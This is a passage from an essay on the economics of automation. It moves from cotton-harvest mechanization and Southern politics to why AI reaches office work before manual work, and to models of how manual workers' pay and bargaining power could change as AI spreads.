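Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21% to cheaper machines. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, also argues that the mechanical picker did not drive people off the land, and that it let cotton growing continue after they had left.

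Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, report that cotton pickers' real pay fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964. If pickers had left mainly for better jobs, they should have become scarce and their pay should have risen. Grove and Heinicke also reconstructed what growers paid to harvest a pound of cotton by machine and by hand, including costs such as housing and transporting the pickers.

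| Region | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

*Cents per pound of cotton, at 1960 prices.*

In the Delta, hand picking became about a third cheaper, but machine picking became cheaper still. Like the farm horses of the 1920s, pickers were replaced even though they cost less than before.

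Grove and Heinicke conclude that cheaper machines explain at least half of the decline in hand picking of cotton, and that better pay elsewhere explains at most 26%. Hand picking also fell unusually fast in the four years when a federal programme, the Soil Bank, paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton.

The two studies differ partly because they cover different years. Peterson and Kislev start in 1930, although commercial production of the machines began only in 1948, so their figures include the war years, when factories drew people away. The result also depends on how one models the labour market. Peterson and Kislev assume that a heavier crop attracts more pickers but does not make growers want more of them. When Grove and Heinicke make the same assumption, they too find that outside wages mattered about three times as much as machines. But growers with more cotton to pick surely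 want more pickers. The fall in pay is also hard to explain if workers were mainly leaving for better jobs.

The economic historian Gavin Wright described the 1940s as a decade of pull and the 1950s as a decade of push, which fits this evidence well. People who left farms during the war had employers competing for them. Those who lost their work in the 1950s were in a weaker position, and parts of the old cotton belt are still among the poorest rural areas in the United States. Displaced people kept some bargaining power where other employers wanted them, and that demand mattered more than whether a machine had taken their old job.

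### Welfare and votes after the cotton picker

Planters who needed sharecroppers had a reason to keep them from getting help elsewhere. In *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, Alston and Ferrie (1993) argue that large landowners used their power in Congress to keep federal welfare programmes out of the South, because workers with government support would have depended less on their landlords. Once machines picked the cotton, Southern congressmen let these programmes expand. Southerners could block welfare laws for so long because they chaired powerful committees, according to a review from the Independent Institute.

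If Alston and Ferrie are right, sharecroppers gained access to welfare partly because planters no longer needed them. But local politicians also had less reason to keep them alive and nearby. In the winter of 1962, during a campaign to register Black voters, local leaders in Greenwood, Mississippi, voted to end a federal food programme. According to the Southern Foodways Alliance's *The Greenwood Food Blockade*, this left more than 20,000 sharecroppers and farm workers without a reliable source of food. De Jong (2016), in *Who Lost the War on Poverty?*, finds that after Black Southerners won the vote, Southern leaders similarly restricted welfare and did little about unemployment, hoping that jobless workers would leave and take their votes with them.

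Some historians connect the cotton picker to the civil rights movement. Holley argues that the machine helped make the movement possible, and Grove and Heinicke argue that it gave Southern politicians less reason to block civil rights laws. Migration also turned race relations from a Southern issue into a national one. These arguments are plausible, but they rest on motives and timing and do not show how much of the change machines caused.

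The history of voter registration points to more direct causes. Wright (2020), in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South*, estimates that 3% of Black Southerners of voting age were registered in 1940. The share began to climb after the Supreme Court struck down all-white primaries in 1944, but it had reached only 29.4% by 1962. It jumped after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which banned literacy tests in much of the South and let the federal government send officials to register voters. In the states covered by the Act, the number of Black elected officials rose from 72 in 1965 to nearly a thousand in 1974. Black neighbourhoods got more paved roads and street lights, and more Black people got public jobs.

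Black Southerners had almost no political power when the cotton economy depended on their labor, and gained a lot of it as that dependence was ending. Mechanization may have weakened the opposition to their political rights, but they won those rights through lawsuits, protest and federal law.

### California's grape strike and the tomato harvester

In September 1965, less than a year after the bracero programme ended, Filipino and Mexican American workers went on strike in the vineyards around Delano, California. No machine could pick table grapes without damaging them, and growers could no longer bring in braceros. But growers could still hire other workers, so the strike alone did not force them to settle.

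The strikers' union, which became the United Farm Workers under Cesar Chavez, asked shoppers to stop buying grapes. In Marshall's account of the plasterers, workers have less bargaining power when buyers can easily do without what they make, but in a boycott this helps the workers, because few people need grapes. In 1970 most of the Delano table-grape growers signed contracts with the union. Five years later, California gave farm workers the right to hold union elections, which the federal labour law of 1935 had not given them.

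The United Farm Workers lost most of its gains. When many of its contracts ran out in 1973, growers signed with a rival union, the Teamsters, and by the late 1980s the United Farm Workers had few contracts left. Machines were not the main reason, since people still picked the table grapes. Even when machines cannot do the work, a union has less power if growers can find other people to do it.

Tomato pickers had a different problem, because public money had helped build the machine that replaced them. In 1979, lawyers for a group of farm workers and small farmers sued the University of California, where Hanna and Lorenzen had developed the tomato and its harvester. They argued that the university was using public funds to help large growers at the expense of everyone else in farming. A judge ruled in 1987 that the university had to consider small farmers more, but an appeals court overturned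 the decision in 1989.

The case for public research was strong if one looked only at the total gains. In 1970 the economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler estimated that society could have paid the workers displaced by the tomato harvester for their lost wages and still had a large net gain. But the workers had no way to make anyone pay them. Cotton pickers had been in the same position. Congress doubled funding for agricultural research in 1946, which helped growers mechanize cotton, but Grove and Heinicke found that governments offered almost nothing to the people who lost their work.

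### Why farm owners kept their political power

When farming mechanized, many families who owned farms sold them because they could not afford the machines or compete with neighbours who could. But the owners who remained kept much of the influence farmers had when there were far more of them.

In 1921, senators from farm states in both parties formed what became known as the farm bloc. During the 1930s, the federal government began to support crop prices and pay farmers to limit production. These programmes continued even as farming declined. In the 1950s, cotton growers who kept within their assigned acreage could sell at supported prices above the market price. In return for Soil Bank payments, growers took 4.9 million acres out of cotton in 1958, equal to 29% of the area they had planted in 1956.

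Payments continued after farming had become a very small part of the economy. In 2020, when farming produced less than 1% of American output, the US government paid farmers a record of about $46 billion, including pandemic relief. This was nearly half of their net income. Large farms have especially benefited from federal policy. A Southern Spaces article about Pete Daniel's history of Black farmers describes how the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to invest in machines and chemicals and bent its policies to help wealthy ones.

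In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave an influential explanation of why small groups can have so much power. He argued that people with a common interest often fail to organize because each of them would benefit from a successful campaign even without contributing to it. This problem is smaller when a group has few members and each has a lot to gain.

Suppose 100 million households each pay $100 toward a $10 billion subsidy for two million farms. Each farm gets $5,000. If half the farms close and the total stays the same, each remaining farm gets $10,000 and has twice as much reason to defend the subsidy. Each household still pays only $100, which is hardly enough to make lobbying against it worthwhile.

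Small numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because millions of farmers remained after the decline. Olson himself put more weight on the private benefits that farm organizations offered their members. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest of them, grew with the help of government agents who advised farmers, and later attracted members with insurance and other services. Farmers joined for these benefits, and their membership fees also paid for lobbying.

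The electoral system also helped farm people. Every state has two senators, so thinly populated farm states have more influence than their numbers would give them. Until the Supreme Court required districts of roughly equal population in the 1960s, rural areas were also over-represented in the House and in many state legislatures. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Alan Gerber and James Snyder found in 2002 that equalizing state districts shifted state spending towards the counties that had been under-represented. Federal farm subsidies survived the change, partly because farm bills since 1973 have usually combined them with food aid, which gives city representatives a reason to vote for the bills.

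Farm owners lost some political fights, such as the one to keep the bracero programme, but their political power declined much less than their share of jobs or output. Together with the history of Black voting in the South, this shows that a group's political power can be far out of proportion to both its size and the economy's need for its work.

That is only partly reassuring for people who lose their work to machines. The farm owners who remained still had land, income and organizations to defend their interests. Hired farm workers also declined in number, but they never received anything like the owners' subsidies.

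## Why AI is reaching office work before most manual work

Computers took over some office work before AI did. *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces a 1997 passage in which the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the progress of computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. He placed arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination among the peaks. By then, computers had been advancing for half a century and had already replaced human calculators and record clerks.

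### How long machines have been replacing office work

The patent research that Kellogg Insight describes is the best evidence on when this change began. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to list about fourteen tasks for each occupation in the US census, for every decade from 1850 to 2010. They converted each task and each patent summary into a string of numbers representing its meaning, and used these to measure how similar the tasks were to the summaries. A task counted as exposed to a patent if their similarity was in the top 5% for the period.

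The matches are mostly sensible but sometimes odd. A refrigerator patent matched ice dealers and a combine harvester patent matched farm labourers, but a patent for a cotton picker's spindle matched textile weavers.

The results confirm that machines started with manual work, but it is less clear when cognitive tasks began to catch up. Kellogg Insight puts the change around the middle of the twentieth century, while in the paper the exposure of cognitive tasks rises steadily only from the mid-1980s. After 1980, software, networking and security systems became the largest source of exposure.

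Exposure can also help workers. One early patent for a calculating machine matched the accountant's task of preparing financial statements, and such a machine may have made accountants more useful. Occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed gained jobs relative to others between 1910 and 1970, but lost jobs between 1960 and 2020. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with job losses in both periods. Early office machines therefore seem to have mostly helped office workers, while computers also replaced some of them.

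Some of these results depend on how accurately a language model describes past work. In comments published with the paper, the economist William Kerr warns that the model may project today's knowledge onto nineteenth-century jobs. Another economist, Christina Patterson, asked a model about the tasks of telephone operators in the 1920s. It listed twelve, including plugging in cords and watching lights, but most were parts of a single task. Liu and colleagues also advise caution about trends over time, because the language of patents changes. The exact dates are uncertain, but computers were clearly replacing some office work decades before AI could write a letter.

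Liu and colleagues also used their model to project that, over the next decade, AI will reduce demand for the most educated fifth of occupations by 0.65% a year relative to the least educated fifth. However, they assumed that AI would replace cognitive tasks, in particular those that take less than a year to learn. The projection therefore shows what would follow if AI automated cognitive work first, but it cannot explain why AI would start there.

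### Moravec's paradox

The most popular explanation is based on Moravec's paradox. In 1988, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. For example, getting a robot to move a chess piece is harder than getting it to choose moves that beat a grandmaster.

Moravec thought evolution was the reason. Animals had been sensing and moving for so long that natural selection had made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", was much newer, and he guessed it was less than 100,000 years old. On this account, walking looks easy only because almost everyone is very good at it.

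A skill's age explains only part of why it is hard to automate. Basic communication is old too, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, therefore adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have helped an animal survive and reproduce. Seeing better than its rivals helps an animal immediately, but communicating better helps little if the others cannot keep up.

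Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while recording the strength of every connection in a brain would take about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Evolution could therefore have improved movement only by changing how the brain is built and how it learns, because the genome is too small to store a finished skill such as catching a ball. AI systems already learn from more data than a person does and use at least as much computation. If they are still clumsier than people, the brain must have better methods for learning to move.

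People differ little in skills that natural selection has already pushed close to their limit, and much more in newer ones. Almost everyone can pour a cup of coffee, but the best mathematicians may achieve ten times as much as ordinary ones. Erdil therefore expects AI to automate a task earlier if the best people are much better at it than typical people with the same training. He expects software engineering, mathematics and novel-writing to be automated early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late. The two groups differ in how much dexterity the work requires rather than in status, since surgeons are well paid and highly educated.

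Erdil calls this picture speculative, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from January 2026, rejects the paradox. The essay points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and computers, and others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. AI researchers find these tasks less interesting and rarely discuss them, so the examples they do discuss make it look as if whatever is hard for people is easy for machines.

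The essay's other main objection is that computers learned to see. Vision is as old as movement in evolutionary terms, and it used to be a standard example of the paradox. But computers suddenly became much better at recognizing objects around 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. The main ideas behind these networks dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book.

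The history of computer vision casts serious doubt on using Moravec's paradox to predict how long a job is safe, but less doubt on using it to explain the order of automation so far. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s. Evolution may well explain why sight and movement took longer, but it does not guarantee that movement will remain difficult.

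### Why software learns and spreads faster than machines

AI is also reaching office work first for more ordinary reasons, one of which is that office work leaves records AI can be trained on. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note on how AI could speed up physical production, cites documents, meeting notes and potentially recordings of computer screens. Programmers have also put a lot of code online. Data on physical work is expensive to collect. For example, a video of a strawberry picker shows where her hand went but not how hard she squeezed.

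Forethought also argues that cognitive tasks are less varied than physical ones, especially in fields such as AI research, and avoid many of the complications of the physical world. For example, a robot picking strawberries has to find the fruit in slightly different places on each plant, but the text of a contract is the same on every screen.

Once AI can do a cognitive task, its use can also spread quickly. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once. Forethought thinks it would take years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even if engineers perfected one tomorrow. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought also estimates that AI methods double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years. These are rough guesses, but even if they are wrong, building a robot takes longer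 than copying a model.

AI also improves faster at tasks where a computer can check the result. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately which moves won. Similarly, a computer can run code to test whether it works. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that the lack of such checks may be what limits AI in law, where nobody can instantly grade a million legal arguments. Strawberry picking is in between, because a crushed berry is clear feedback, but each attempt takes time and may ruin a berry.

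The same essay described AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research as very much unsolved. That is already out of date for mathematics, where AI has begun to settle open problems. But this success supports the essay's point about checking, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof.

AI companies also have a special interest in code because they employ many programmers. A model that is good at programming can help them build the next model, whereas McCormick could not use his reapers to build better ones.

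All these reasons apply to programming, so we cannot tell from its early automation which of them matters most. For other jobs, they conflict. Lawyers produce plenty of text, but computers cannot easily check their arguments. The best senior managers are far better than typical ones, which by Erdil's rule should make their work easier to automate. But he notes that there is little data on management work and that there are social and legal reasons to keep people in charge, so he expects AI to make managers more productive instead of replacing them.

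### Which jobs are most exposed

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) turned several of these ideas into scores. It used language models to rate 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The ratings covered how much people differ in ability, how much data is available, how much the task depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and how much better the brain's methods are than AI's. Jobs in management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed, and jobs in maintenance, farming and construction as the least.

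This ranking cannot confirm Moravec's paradox, because Schaal built the paradox into the scores. But it agrees fairly well with an earlier index by Eloundou and colleagues, which measured whether GPT-4 could halve the time a task takes (the correlation is 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Schaal also cites research in which the earlier index correlated at more than 0.7 with people's actual use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot. Actual use is better evidence than agreement between two sets of ratings, but it is little help in predicting when a robot could repair a boiler.

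Schaal found no positive relationship between indices from before large language models and his own. Two of the older indices, one based on patents and the other on AI benchmarks, correlated at only 0.31 with each other. A ranking from 2019 would have been a poor guide to the jobs that AI reached a few years later, and today's rankings could become just as unreliable if robots improve quickly. Kerr raises this problem with the projection by Liu and colleagues, which treats AI as purely cognitive even though companies are investing heavily in combining it with robots.

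### How good pay attracts automation

Bargaining power can also affect the order in which work is automated, because employers decide which of the tasks AI can do are worth automating. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, this choice depends partly on worker rents, the pay workers receive above what they could earn elsewhere.

Suppose two clerks are equally productive and could each earn 40 elsewhere. One earns 40, and the other earns 60 under a union contract that the employer cannot change. A program could do either job for 50. Replacing the first clerk would raise the employer's costs by 10, while replacing the second would lower them by 10, so the employer keeps the first and replaces the second.

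The second clerk then takes a job that pays 40, which is 20 less than before. Together, the employer and the clerk are 10 worse off, because the employer spent 50 on a program to free a worker whose time was worth only 40 elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume for this argument that new technology is equally likely to suit high-rent and low-rent tasks, so their model doesn't explain why AI could write code before it could pick fruit. In the model, employers automate more of the high-rent tasks because doing so saves them more money. This helps explain which office workers an employer replaces once AI can do the work of several of them.

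Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that automation accounts for 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by about 3%, but the inefficient loss of well-paid jobs cancelled an estimated 60% to 90% of this gain.

Nobody can observe rents directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used signs such as how rarely people quit a job and how much pay they lose if it disappears. They also tested their model's prediction that, within groups exposed to automation, wages fall most for fairly well-paid people, because the worst-paid have no rents to lose and machines may be unable to do some of the best-paid jobs. The largest losses were indeed between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay in each group. This is reasonable evidence that rents affected the order in which work was automated in the past, but the data end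 before modern AI.

Acemoglu and Restrepo do not count high pay as a rent when it reflects a rare skill or compensates for a dangerous job. If a programmer earns twice as much as her colleague because she writes twice as much code of the same quality, replacing her saves no more per line of code than replacing her colleague.

### How licences can delay automation

AI could replace tasks in much better-paid jobs than earlier technologies could. In 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, the economist Michael Webb reports that exposure to robots was highest in low-paid jobs and exposure to software was highest in jobs with middling pay. Exposure to AI peaked at around the 88th percentile of pay, among people such as lawyers and accountants, and was lower for chief executives.

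Many of the most exposed jobs require a licence. Acemoglu and Restrepo list licensing rules among the causes of rents, because limiting who may do a job can keep pay high. Higher pay gives employers more reason to replace licensed workers, but the law can forbid them to do so, however much they would save.

Webb expects the legal barrier to delay automation for a long time. Professional bodies in medicine and law help decide who may practise, and they have powerful lobbies. At the time of the interview, he thought language models were already good enough to prescribe medicine, but he questioned whether this would be legal even ten years later. He argued that legislators can still ban the use of the technology, however fast it improves.

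This is only a forecast, and it is more convincing for some parts of a profession than for others. Licensing rules typically limit who may sign a prescription or represent a client in court, but they have less effect on who drafts letters or searches old cases. A law firm could therefore keep its partners and hire fewer junior lawyers without breaking them. Programmers usually need no licence, so there is one less obstacle to automating their work.

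Doctors can ask their professional association to lobby the government. Most farm workers had no comparable protection, and English labourers who wanted to keep threshing machines out in 1830 had to break them.

### Which farm drivers carry over

A farm machine had to be physically able to do a task before its price mattered. Grain, for example, was easier to harvest by machine than fruit because it could be handled roughly. AI also has to be able to do a task before its price matters, but different things make a task feasible. Coding is easier to automate than plumbing because AI companies have more data on it and computers can check the result.

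Most office work has no close equivalent to farm size, but telephone exchanges did, as 80,000 Hours discusses with Webb. An inventor had built an automatic exchange by 1892, but the number of human operators in the United States kept growing until 1920, and the last manual exchange survived until about 1980. The equipment was expensive even for an exchange that handled few calls, so AT&T, which had a monopoly, automated the big cities first and left rural exchanges, some with only one operator, until much later.

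This is the same kind of threshold that David found for reapers, but measured in calls instead of acres. AI software usually has no such threshold because customers can pay for what they use, so a lawyer who works alone can use the same model as a large firm. Robots do have a threshold, because a strawberry-picking robot costs the same whether a farm needs it for two weeks or all year.

Even cheap software can be expensive to use well, because a business may have to reorganize around it. Webb points out that electricity and computers both took about 30 years to reach half of their eventual adoption, even though computers came much later. Office workers may therefore keep doing tasks for years after AI is able to do them. The delay could be shorter this time, since AI can work with documents and programs that people already use. But employers won't necessarily change quickly just because software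 can be copied quickly.

Labour shortages seem to have mattered less for AI than for farm machinery. The end of the bracero programme pushed tomato growers to buy harvesters, and it pushed inventors to work on the crops that had lost the most workers. AI companies had reasons to start with code even without a shortage of programmers, though programmers' high salaries made coding more attractive to automate.

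Jack Hanna bred a tomato that a harvester could pick, and employers can also change a job or a building to suit automation. Kerr describes a warehouse in which robots fetch the goods. The system tracks where each item is, so nobody has to group items by type or owner. The robots can also use deep shelves that people could not easily reach.

Kerr thinks employers have an unusually strong reason to automate the last human task in a building. As long as one person works in a warehouse, the shelves and aisles must leave room for her, and the building has to be somewhere she can get to. Replacing her saves her wage and also lets the owner redesign or move the whole operation.

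## The view that manual workers gain power while machines still need them

A building firm that uses AI to draw plans, order materials and keep the accounts still needs people to lay the pipes. If AI makes the office work nearly free, the firm can take on more buildings until it runs out of pipefitters. It and every other firm in the same position then have a reason to pay pipefitters more. On this view, when AI makes office work cheaper, the supply of manual labour limits how much firms can produce, and manual workers gain power for as long as no machine can replace them.

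### Where the money goes when a task becomes cheap

The economist Benjamin Jones made this argument in AI Frontiers in March 2026. By 2001, a combine could process a million pounds of corn in eight hours. Corn now sells for about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs around $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, storage, processing, packaging and shops, where people still do many of the tasks. Jones concludes that spending moves towards whatever machines do badly.

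Computers follow the same pattern. A smartphone can do about 500 billion multiplications in the minute a person would need for one, yet business investment in computers and software peaks at around 4% of GDP. Machines can do a lot of work and still account for a small share of income, because each piece of work becomes cheap. If AI makes office work cheap in the same way, Jones expects workers' share of income to rise.

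He therefore hopes that AI will be far better than people at the work it takes over. An AI that was only slightly better would put people out of work without making anything much cheaper, and its owners would collect a large part of what customers spend.

The corn chip example shows where the money goes, but is weaker evidence about bargaining power. Many people share the money that shoppers spend on getting corn to them, and a supermarket can easily replace one shelf stacker with another. Manual workers gain power only if employers have to pay each of them more.

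### Baumol's barbers

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) described one way that pay can rise in jobs that never become more productive. As *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* explains, Baumol divided the economy into a progressive sector, where productivity grows quickly, and a sector where it does not. He assumed that wages in both sectors grow at the pace set by the progressive sector.

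Suppose a furniture worker makes ten chairs a day, a barber gives ten haircuts, and they earn the same. Better tools then let the furniture worker make twenty chairs, and her employer doubles her pay. Barbershops have to double barbers' pay too, or the barbers will leave to make chairs. Barbers now earn twice as much for the same ten haircuts a day, so a haircut that used to cost as much as one chair now costs as much as two. Economists call this "cost disease".

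Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found that relative prices clearly rose in American industries where technology stagnated between 1948 and 2001, much as Baumol expected. The output of those industries fell relative to that of other industries, so the rising prices did not mean that customers would buy the same amount at any price.

But the barber in this story gets a raise because he could leave to make chairs. If AI does all the work in the progressive sector, he loses that option. Baumol's cost disease therefore supports Jones's claim about prices better than it supports the claim that manual workers will gain power. For their pay to rise after office jobs disappear, cheap office work has to make manual work more valuable.

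### Two tasks and a hundred people

A small example shows when that happens. An economy has a hundred people, fifty doing cognitive work and fifty doing manual work, and each supplies one unit. Output Y depends on the cognitive input C and the manual input M:

Y = (½Cʳ + ½Mʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Economists call this an equal-weight CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". The elasticity σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, as in Hicks's formula for the plasterers. If σ is below 1, the two are complements in the sense used here, which means that when one becomes more plentiful, the other's share of income rises. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and the share of the one that became more plentiful rises instead. If σ is 1, the shares never change and the formula becomes Y = √(C × M).

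If employers compete for workers, they pay each manual worker what one more unit of manual work would add to output:

wage = ½ × (Y/M)^(1/σ)

At the start, both inputs are 50, output is 50, and everyone earns 0.5. Machines then raise the cognitive input to 450 and keep it there even if the office workers leave.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r equals −1 and output is 1 ÷ (½/450 + ½/50), or 90. The manual wage is ½ × (90/50)², or 1.62. The 50 manual workers together earn 81 of the 90, or 90% of all income. The same steps give the other rows.

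| Elasticity | Output | Manual wage | Manual workers' share of income | Office wage | Manual wage if all office workers switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 1.62 | 90% | 0.02 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 150 | 1.50 | 50% | 0.17 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 200 | 1.00 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.78 |

*All columns except the last assume that nobody changes jobs.*

Office workers would want to switch. If all fifty do, the manual input doubles to 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to about 164 and the manual wage falls from 1.62 to about 1.34. Newcomers lower the wage in every row, but it stays above the original 0.5. In this formula, the wage depends only on the ratio of cognitive to manual work. Machines raised that ratio from 1 to 9, and the newcomers reduce it to 4.5.

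Higher pay does not always mean more power. With an elasticity of 2, the manual wage doubles, but the economy becomes better able to do without manual workers. A strike by all of them would have cut output by 75% before the machines came, but would cut it by only 44% afterwards. With an elasticity of 1 or less, such a strike would stop production completely in either period, and there would be more production to lose after the machines came.

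The example also supports Jones's point about AI that is only slightly better. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, all the office workers switch to manual work, and a machine does for 0.45 what an office worker did for 0.5. Everyone's wage rises only to about 0.55, and the owners of the machines receive 47% of income. An accountant who is a fifth less productive at manual work would earn less than before. With 450 units of machine work, the owners receive only 18% of income, and people earn 1.34.

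A great deal therefore depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured directly for cognitive and manual work. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model of automation to historical data with an elasticity among tasks substantially below 1. They call the tasks that people still do "weak links", because slow progress on them holds back output even after machines have taken over most other tasks. This supports the first row of the table, but their model covers tasks in general. The elasticity could also rise if AI makes manual work easier to avoid, for example by helping people see a doctor by video instead of visiting a clinic.

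### The same result in reverse

The example works the same way whichever task machines take over. If they raised the manual input from 50 to 450 instead, office workers would earn 1.62, 1.5 or 1.0, and manual workers would be looking for new jobs. *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (2023) models both cases together, with robots replacing low-skill workers and AI replacing high-skill workers. In that model, AI narrows the pay gap between the two groups only if a certain condition holds.

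The order of automation therefore determines which group gains, but it affects people as a whole only if the two groups or their jobs differ. One difference is how many people could move into the remaining work. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, report that manual occupations account for 44% of American employment and 30% of earnings. The manual workforce would therefore grow 2.3-fold if everyone else moved into manual jobs, while the non-manual workforce would grow 1.8-fold if all manual workers moved into non-manual jobs.

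How long the work takes to learn probably matters more, because a former accountant would need years to become an electrician. If only ten of the fifty office workers in the example could do manual work, the manual wage would be 1.56 at an elasticity of 0.5, close to its level before anyone switched. Automating cognitive work first should therefore help electricians more than fruit pickers.

### When newcomers have to share the tools

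Manual workers also need trucks, tools and buildings, which the two-task example leaves out but Kording and Marinescu's model includes. The model has an intelligence sector, where AI can replace people, and a physical sector, which covers all work that somebody has to do in person, including surgery and classroom teaching. Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors at 0.6, a figure they took from estimates of how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with equipment.

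In the main simulation, AI takes over more and more intelligence tasks while the amounts of AI and physical equipment stay the same. Wages first rise because cheaper intelligence makes physical work more productive. They later fall because most office workers have moved to the physical sector, where everyone has to share the same amount of equipment. Doubling the equipment makes the early rise steeper and the peak higher.

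This later fall in wages is a possibility rather than a forecast. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's other values to illustrate a rise followed by a fall. When they gave physical work a weight of 0.35 in total output instead of 0.2, wages rose throughout. Wages also did not fall when the amount of AI doubled every six months, or even every two years, during a five-year period of automation. But when AI grew at the slower rate and the elasticity was 1.33, wages fell and then slowly recovered.

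More AI cannot raise wages forever when the elasticity is below 1, because cognitive work cannot fully replace manual work. However good the plan for a building is, the pipes still have to be laid. In the two-task example with an elasticity of 0.5 and fifty manual workers, output never passes 100 and the manual wage never passes 2, however much cognitive work machines do. Kording and Marinescu call this limit "intelligence saturation".

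Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found a much sharper fall in wages in a model that does not separate cognitive from physical work. When machines are plentiful and tasks strongly complement each other, wages grow until machines do about 80% of tasks. Once machines do about 83%, wages drop by roughly 85%, because so many people are competing for so few remaining tasks that their labour is no longer scarce. Rising pay therefore does not prove that workers are safe from replacement, just as the growing number of farm horses did not prove that horses were.

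### How long the gain could last

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives dates for automation that starts with cognitive work. Its example has one cognitive and one physical task, with equal weights and an elasticity of 1. People or computers can do either task, but a computer needs ten million times as many operations to replace an hour of physical work as an hour of cognitive work.

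People supply a billion hours of work a year. Replacing all of those hours would take 10²³ operations a year in the cognitive task and 10³⁰ in the physical task. The world starts with 10²² operations a year, and this number grows by about 22% annually, so it passes the cognitive threshold after about 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92.

Labour's share of income falls to one half by the first date, stays there until the second, and then falls towards zero. Bara puts it at zero by year 100, but the formula in the model he builds on implies a share of about 17% in that year and 1% around year 115.

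Labour's share stays at half between the two dates because the weights are equal and the elasticity is 1, as in the middle row of the earlier table. With a lower elasticity the share would rise, and with a higher one it would fall. If computers could never do some essential physical task, labour would keep its half forever.

The eighty-year gap is much less reliable. It depends only on how fast computing power grows and on the ten-million-fold difference in how much of it the two tasks need. If computing power doubled every year, machines would take over the cognitive task after about three years and the physical one after about 27. The billion hours are also the work of only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a larger workforce would delay both dates by the same amount.

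Bara's formulas also imply that manual wages would rise more than 3,000-fold over the eighty years between the two dates, or by about 10% a year. It is hard to believe that employers would keep paying such wages for that long without finding a way to avoid them.

Bara built on the model of full automation in Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or if its value rises without limit. He suggests that bottlenecks may include feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods, all of which involve a lot of manual work. He lists hospitality as work the economy could grow without, so waiters may gain less than builders.

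Restrepo expects workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do to enjoy "large temporary wage premiums". How these premiums end depends on what was limiting automation. If computing power is scarce, employers automate gradually and pay changes smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and only a working method is missing, employers adopt the method as soon as somebody finds it, and a worker who loses the last task that machines could not do sees her pay drop at once.

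A method for controlling robots could arrive suddenly, but manufacturers would still need time to build the robots, which would give manual workers some warning. Even a temporary gain in bargaining power can have lasting effects if workers use it well. For example, a plumber who earns three times as much for ten years can buy a good deal of property.

### A boom that builds the robots

Building those robots could temporarily raise demand for manual workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers what would happen if AI could do all human cognitive work. Robots would then be very profitable, but the factories to make them would not yet exist. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and idle factories would start up again. Binder thinks more people would "plausibly" crowd into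 factories while the boom lasted.

This would put workers in a strong bargaining position, because every month of delay would cost investors a lot of money. The situation would resemble the 1940s, when factories competed for people who had been picking cotton. But Binder offers the hiring boom as a plausible guess, and his calculations do not test it. His more detailed model of the transition, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, assumes from the start that robots can replace workers.

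That model is still useful for judging how long such a boom might last. In it, the number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth year if factories run around the clock. Electricity production, one of the slowest parts of the economy to expand, takes about two and a half to four years to double, or longer if building new plants causes delays. Construction workers might therefore have several very good years, but the boom probably wouldn't last for decades.

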